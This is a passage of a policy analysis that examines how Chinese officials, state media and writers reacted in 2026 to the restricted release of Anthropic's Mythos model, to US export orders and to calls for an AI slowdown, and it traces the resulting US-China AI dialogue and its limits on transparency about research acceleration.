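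Founder Park came closest to discussing research acceleration. It predicted that once companies stopped selling their best models, weaker competitors could not distill them and would struggle even to find out how they worked. It also expected AI companies to become more secretive internally to prevent leaks. Founder Park attributed these changes to commercial pressure and never mentioned a struggle between states, though a foreign government might fear the same future.

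These writers address programmers and founders, many of whom admire American products. Their articles show that an informed Chinese reader can see the restriction as reasonable or merely greedy, but are poor evidence of what officials believed.

### A refused request and an export order

In May the New York Times reported that Anthropic had refused a request for Chinese access to Mythos. Such a request can have a harmless purpose, because a government could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in its own networks before an attacker found them. But it could also use Mythos to look for flaws in American networks, or train its own model on Mythos's outputs. Anthropic had no obvious way to allow the first use and prevent the others.

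The refusal resembles the refused checks in the historical cases, where secrecy deepened suspicion. But Germany's and Iraq's rivals wanted to verify a claim, while access to Mythos would have given China a tool. Even if an independent test had confirmed everything Anthropic had said about the model, Chinese networks would have been just as exposed.

The American government became directly involved in June. According to *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, an August Bloomberg report in The Business Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign entities anywhere in the world. Anthropic disabled the models until it reached a resolution with the administration.

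Before the order, an official in Beijing could attribute the restrictions to one company's caution or dislike of China. Afterwards, the official also had to consider that Washington could decide which foreigners used the best American models. But the order also applied to allies, so it is weak evidence of a plan aimed at China.

The administration was also feuding with Anthropic and had banned the federal government from using its technology, which would be an odd step for a government planning to dominate its rivals with Mythos. But the feud had started because Anthropic insisted on extra safeguards for military use, so a suspicious analyst could conclude that the American military wanted to use such models with fewer limits.

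### Anxiety in Beijing

By August, according to the unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, officials in Beijing worried that models like Mythos could be used as offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. That question comes close to reading hostile intent into the restriction, since it suggests the officials doubted Anthropic's stated reason. But they reportedly directed it at the company, not the US government.

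This is weak evidence because The Business Times gives neither the number nor the rank of the officials, and the people describing their views may have had a motive for talking. Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, with talks on AI expected beforehand, and a report that China felt threatened could help its negotiators ask for concessions.

The same people said Chinese officials were drawing up possible sanctions and trade restrictions in case the United States punished Chinese AI companies first, but were not preparing any immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions in July, as part of the distillation dispute. The plans reported four months after the announcement of Mythos concerned trade retaliation, and nothing in them suggested that Beijing was considering a preventive attack.

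Some Chinese officials may have accepted the principle of restricted release. In August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, proposed that developers release future models in tiers, with access based on each model's power and risk. Officials had also discussed the risks of increasingly powerful Chinese models with companies including Alibaba. If China restricts its own companies' models for safety, it will be hard for it to treat every foreign restriction as hostile, though it could still object to being denied access.

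The most senior public reaction came on 13 September from Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes his signed article in the journal of China's internet regulator. In it, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and wrote that they marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find software flaws and develop malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. He said this posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, but gave no example of an attack.

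Chen also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR. He warned about "hostile forces" using AI against China's political system, and about foreign spy agencies using it to collect Chinese data. The published accounts of his article do not mention any complaint that American laboratories were hiding their progress.

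A minister's signed article carries more authority than an anonymous remark, but Chen's ministry exists to warn about foreign threats, and he may have been writing partly to make Chinese companies improve their security. His description of Mythos also largely matched Anthropic's. He could name the model only because Anthropic had announced it, so in this case disclosure gave a rival's security service a specific model to fear.

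### How Beijing answered a call to slow down

On 12 September, the day before Chen's article appeared, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that pacing it globally would require cooperation with China, and that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. He urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call for a slowdown.

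Two Chinese state newspapers treated the proposal as an attempt to keep China behind. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The next day, China Daily described the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China Daily also compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, complained more generally of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

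The newspapers came closer to alleging a bid for dominance than Chen or the unnamed officials had, in response to a proposal that Amodei had published in full. He had said he wanted the United States to stay ahead, so they didn't need to guess at his motives. But China Daily's claim of coordination is hard to reconcile with President Trump's reaction. WYSO reports that he dismissed the calls for government action to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

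State media also criticize American policy so often that another critical editorial is weak evidence of what leaders believe. Suppose state media would attack such a proposal 95% of the time if Chinese leaders feared a bid for dominance, and 85% of the time if they did not. An analyst who initially put the probability of that fear at 50% should raise it to only about 53% after reading the editorials.

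"Dominance" can also mean a lead in an industry, which is much less than lasting control over other states. China's Commerce Ministry seems to have had this narrower meaning in mind when it responded to American accusations of distillation by accusing the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Xi also complained about exclusion at a conference in Shanghai in July. He said that AI should not be a solo performance by one country, and urged states to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026).

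On 14 September, the same day as the China Daily editorial, the Standardization Administration of China issued an updated AI safety framework under the guidance of the internet regulator. According to The Straits Times, the framework describes a tendency toward "recursive self-improvement" in AI and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of its development might exceed what humans can anticipate and control. Amodei had used the same concept to argue for caution.

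The quoted passages describe self-improvement as a danger of the technology and contain no accusation that a foreign state is pursuing it. They are also some evidence that policymakers, at least in China, will not dismiss the idea as science fiction. Officials who take self-improvement seriously have more reason to worry about a laboratory that hides how fast its research is moving, but also more reason to talk to the country where it is based.

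In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both published evidence of how much AI was contributing to their research, but no official Chinese response to the figures is known. The official reactions concerned the proposed slowdown, and the editorials appeared a few days before Anthropic published its automation index. Chinese officials may have found the figures unimportant, distrusted them, or studied them without commenting, so the episode does not show how China responds to disclosure.

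The table lists what each Chinese reaction objected to.

| Reaction | Objection |
|---|---|
| GeekPark writer, April | None, since the writer defended the restriction |
| Founder Park, April | Exclusion, and a commercial motive for it |
| Unnamed officials, August | Capability and exclusion |
| Chen Yixin, September | Capability, and the use of a lead to hold others back |
| Global Times and China Daily, September | Amodei's stated aims, and exclusion |
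| Foreign Ministry, September | The tone of the warnings about China |

None of these reactions includes an objection to concealment. Perhaps concealment worried nobody, but Chinese officials may also not have known that anything was being concealed, or may not have wanted to reveal what their spies had found.

### Treating companies as arms of the state

If officials in Beijing assume that American companies work for the American government, they will see those companies' trade secrets as state secrets. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that concern about Anthropic was part of a broader anxiety about American AI companies. He cited the companies' ability to collect customers' data and share it with the government or the military.

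Xiao reported in 2025 that Chinese military researchers made a similar assumption about Google DeepMind, treating the laboratory's abilities as those of the American state. Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to a company owned by private shareholders, so the American armed forces may have had no access to the work that impressed the Chinese researchers. Researchers who applied the same reasoning to research acceleration would count a speedup at Anthropic as a speedup in American military research, even while Anthropic was fighting the government in court. Patell and Guest warned of this kind of mistake.

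The assumption is reasonable as a precaution. A government can buy a company's products, order it to cooperate or, as in June, control its exports, so a military planner has good reason to count private laboratories as part of a rival's potential strength. But the planner would be wrong to treat a company's silence as evidence of what the government wants. Military researchers may also exaggerate foreign abilities to obtain funding for their own work.

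American officials do the same with Chinese companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of firms that it said supported the Chinese military. In June China placed export controls on two American rare earth companies, which The Business Times describes as retaliation. The Pentagon's assumption has some basis because Chinese law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, but that doesn't show why a particular company keeps its methods secret.

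### How Americans read Chinese AI

American officials have said little in public about what they infer from Chinese secrecy. After meeting Chinese negotiators on 20 September, Bessent said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). He did not name any hidden program or accuse China of hiding its research speed.

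Restrictions on researchers' travel are a more specific sign of Chinese secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that the travelers would reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. An American analyst could infer from these restrictions that Beijing considers AI important to national security. But the restrictions are weak evidence that Beijing seeks dominance, because a government that feared only espionage or arrests would impose them too.

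One American accusation did involve active concealment. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls on chips, and that it was helping the Chinese military. If the first claim is true, the concealment had an obvious practical purpose, since DeepSeek could not have bought the chips openly. The official treated it as part of a pattern of cooperation with the Chinese state. This official is no stronger a source than the unnamed people who described Beijing's anxiety about Mythos.

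Open Chinese models have not reassured Washington much either. President Trump called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 a "wake-up call" for American industry, although he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. That April, a House of Representatives committee called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security, citing concerns that included data collection, censorship and the copying of American models. When Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released a system in July 2026 that reportedly rivaled some of the best American models, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

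A developer can release an open model without saying how it made the model, and American officials have concluded that the undisclosed methods include distillation. They based this partly on evidence that American companies say they have, as well as on the developer's silence. Still, releasing the model drew attention to what the developer had not disclosed.

The Business Times notes that open models also help Beijing present itself as a champion of widely shared AI and may increase its influence over future standards. American officials can therefore suspect China's motives whether its companies publish a model or keep it secret. Beijing showed similar suspicion of the slowdown proposal. Its newspapers read the proposal as a pursuit of dominance, although it included cooperation as well as restrictions.

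Many American statements about China's aims do not depend on secrecy. Bessent warned that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Someone who already holds such views will probably be suspicious of a Chinese laboratory that keeps its work secret, but would not be greatly reassured if the laboratory were open about it.

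### The US-China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The talks illustrate the transparency-security trade-off, and Chinese negotiators could read in the press that some Americans hoped to benefit from it.

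Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue on AI in New York on 20 September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains a single sentence about AI. *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), from the financial news outlet 第一财经, quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying the dialogue was part of the regular trade consultations. But according to The Business Times, the US trade representative said that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion. The dialogue therefore addressed Washington's wish for transparency but not China's exclusion from advanced American technology, one of Beijing's main complaints.

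After the leaders met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a permanent dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised another exchange "by November", while China promised one "in November".

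Neither announcement mentions research acceleration, and the topics Bessent has described cover it only indirectly. In September he told CNBC that he wanted a shared understanding of risks such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. On 10 November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

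Tests before release would miss models that a laboratory uses only internally, which may be the ones that speed up its research most. The incident channel would also miss AI systems that doubled a laboratory's research speed without anything going wrong, because neither government would have an incident to report. The two sides could discuss self-improvement as one of the general risks of AI, using China's safety framework as a source of common language, but neither has said publicly that they have done so.

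Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on chips, including chips in data centers outside China where Chinese entities rent computing power. Xi called at the meeting for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump said afterwards that minimal safeguards would be positive, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

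The most concrete result, reported by Bessent in an interview on 20 November, was an agreement between both leaders that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation. In the same interview, summarized in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. Even if both sides observe it, neither will learn from it how fast the other's research is advancing.

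The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next exchange for 27 November. No public account of it is known, so it is unclear whether it took place or whether research acceleration came up.
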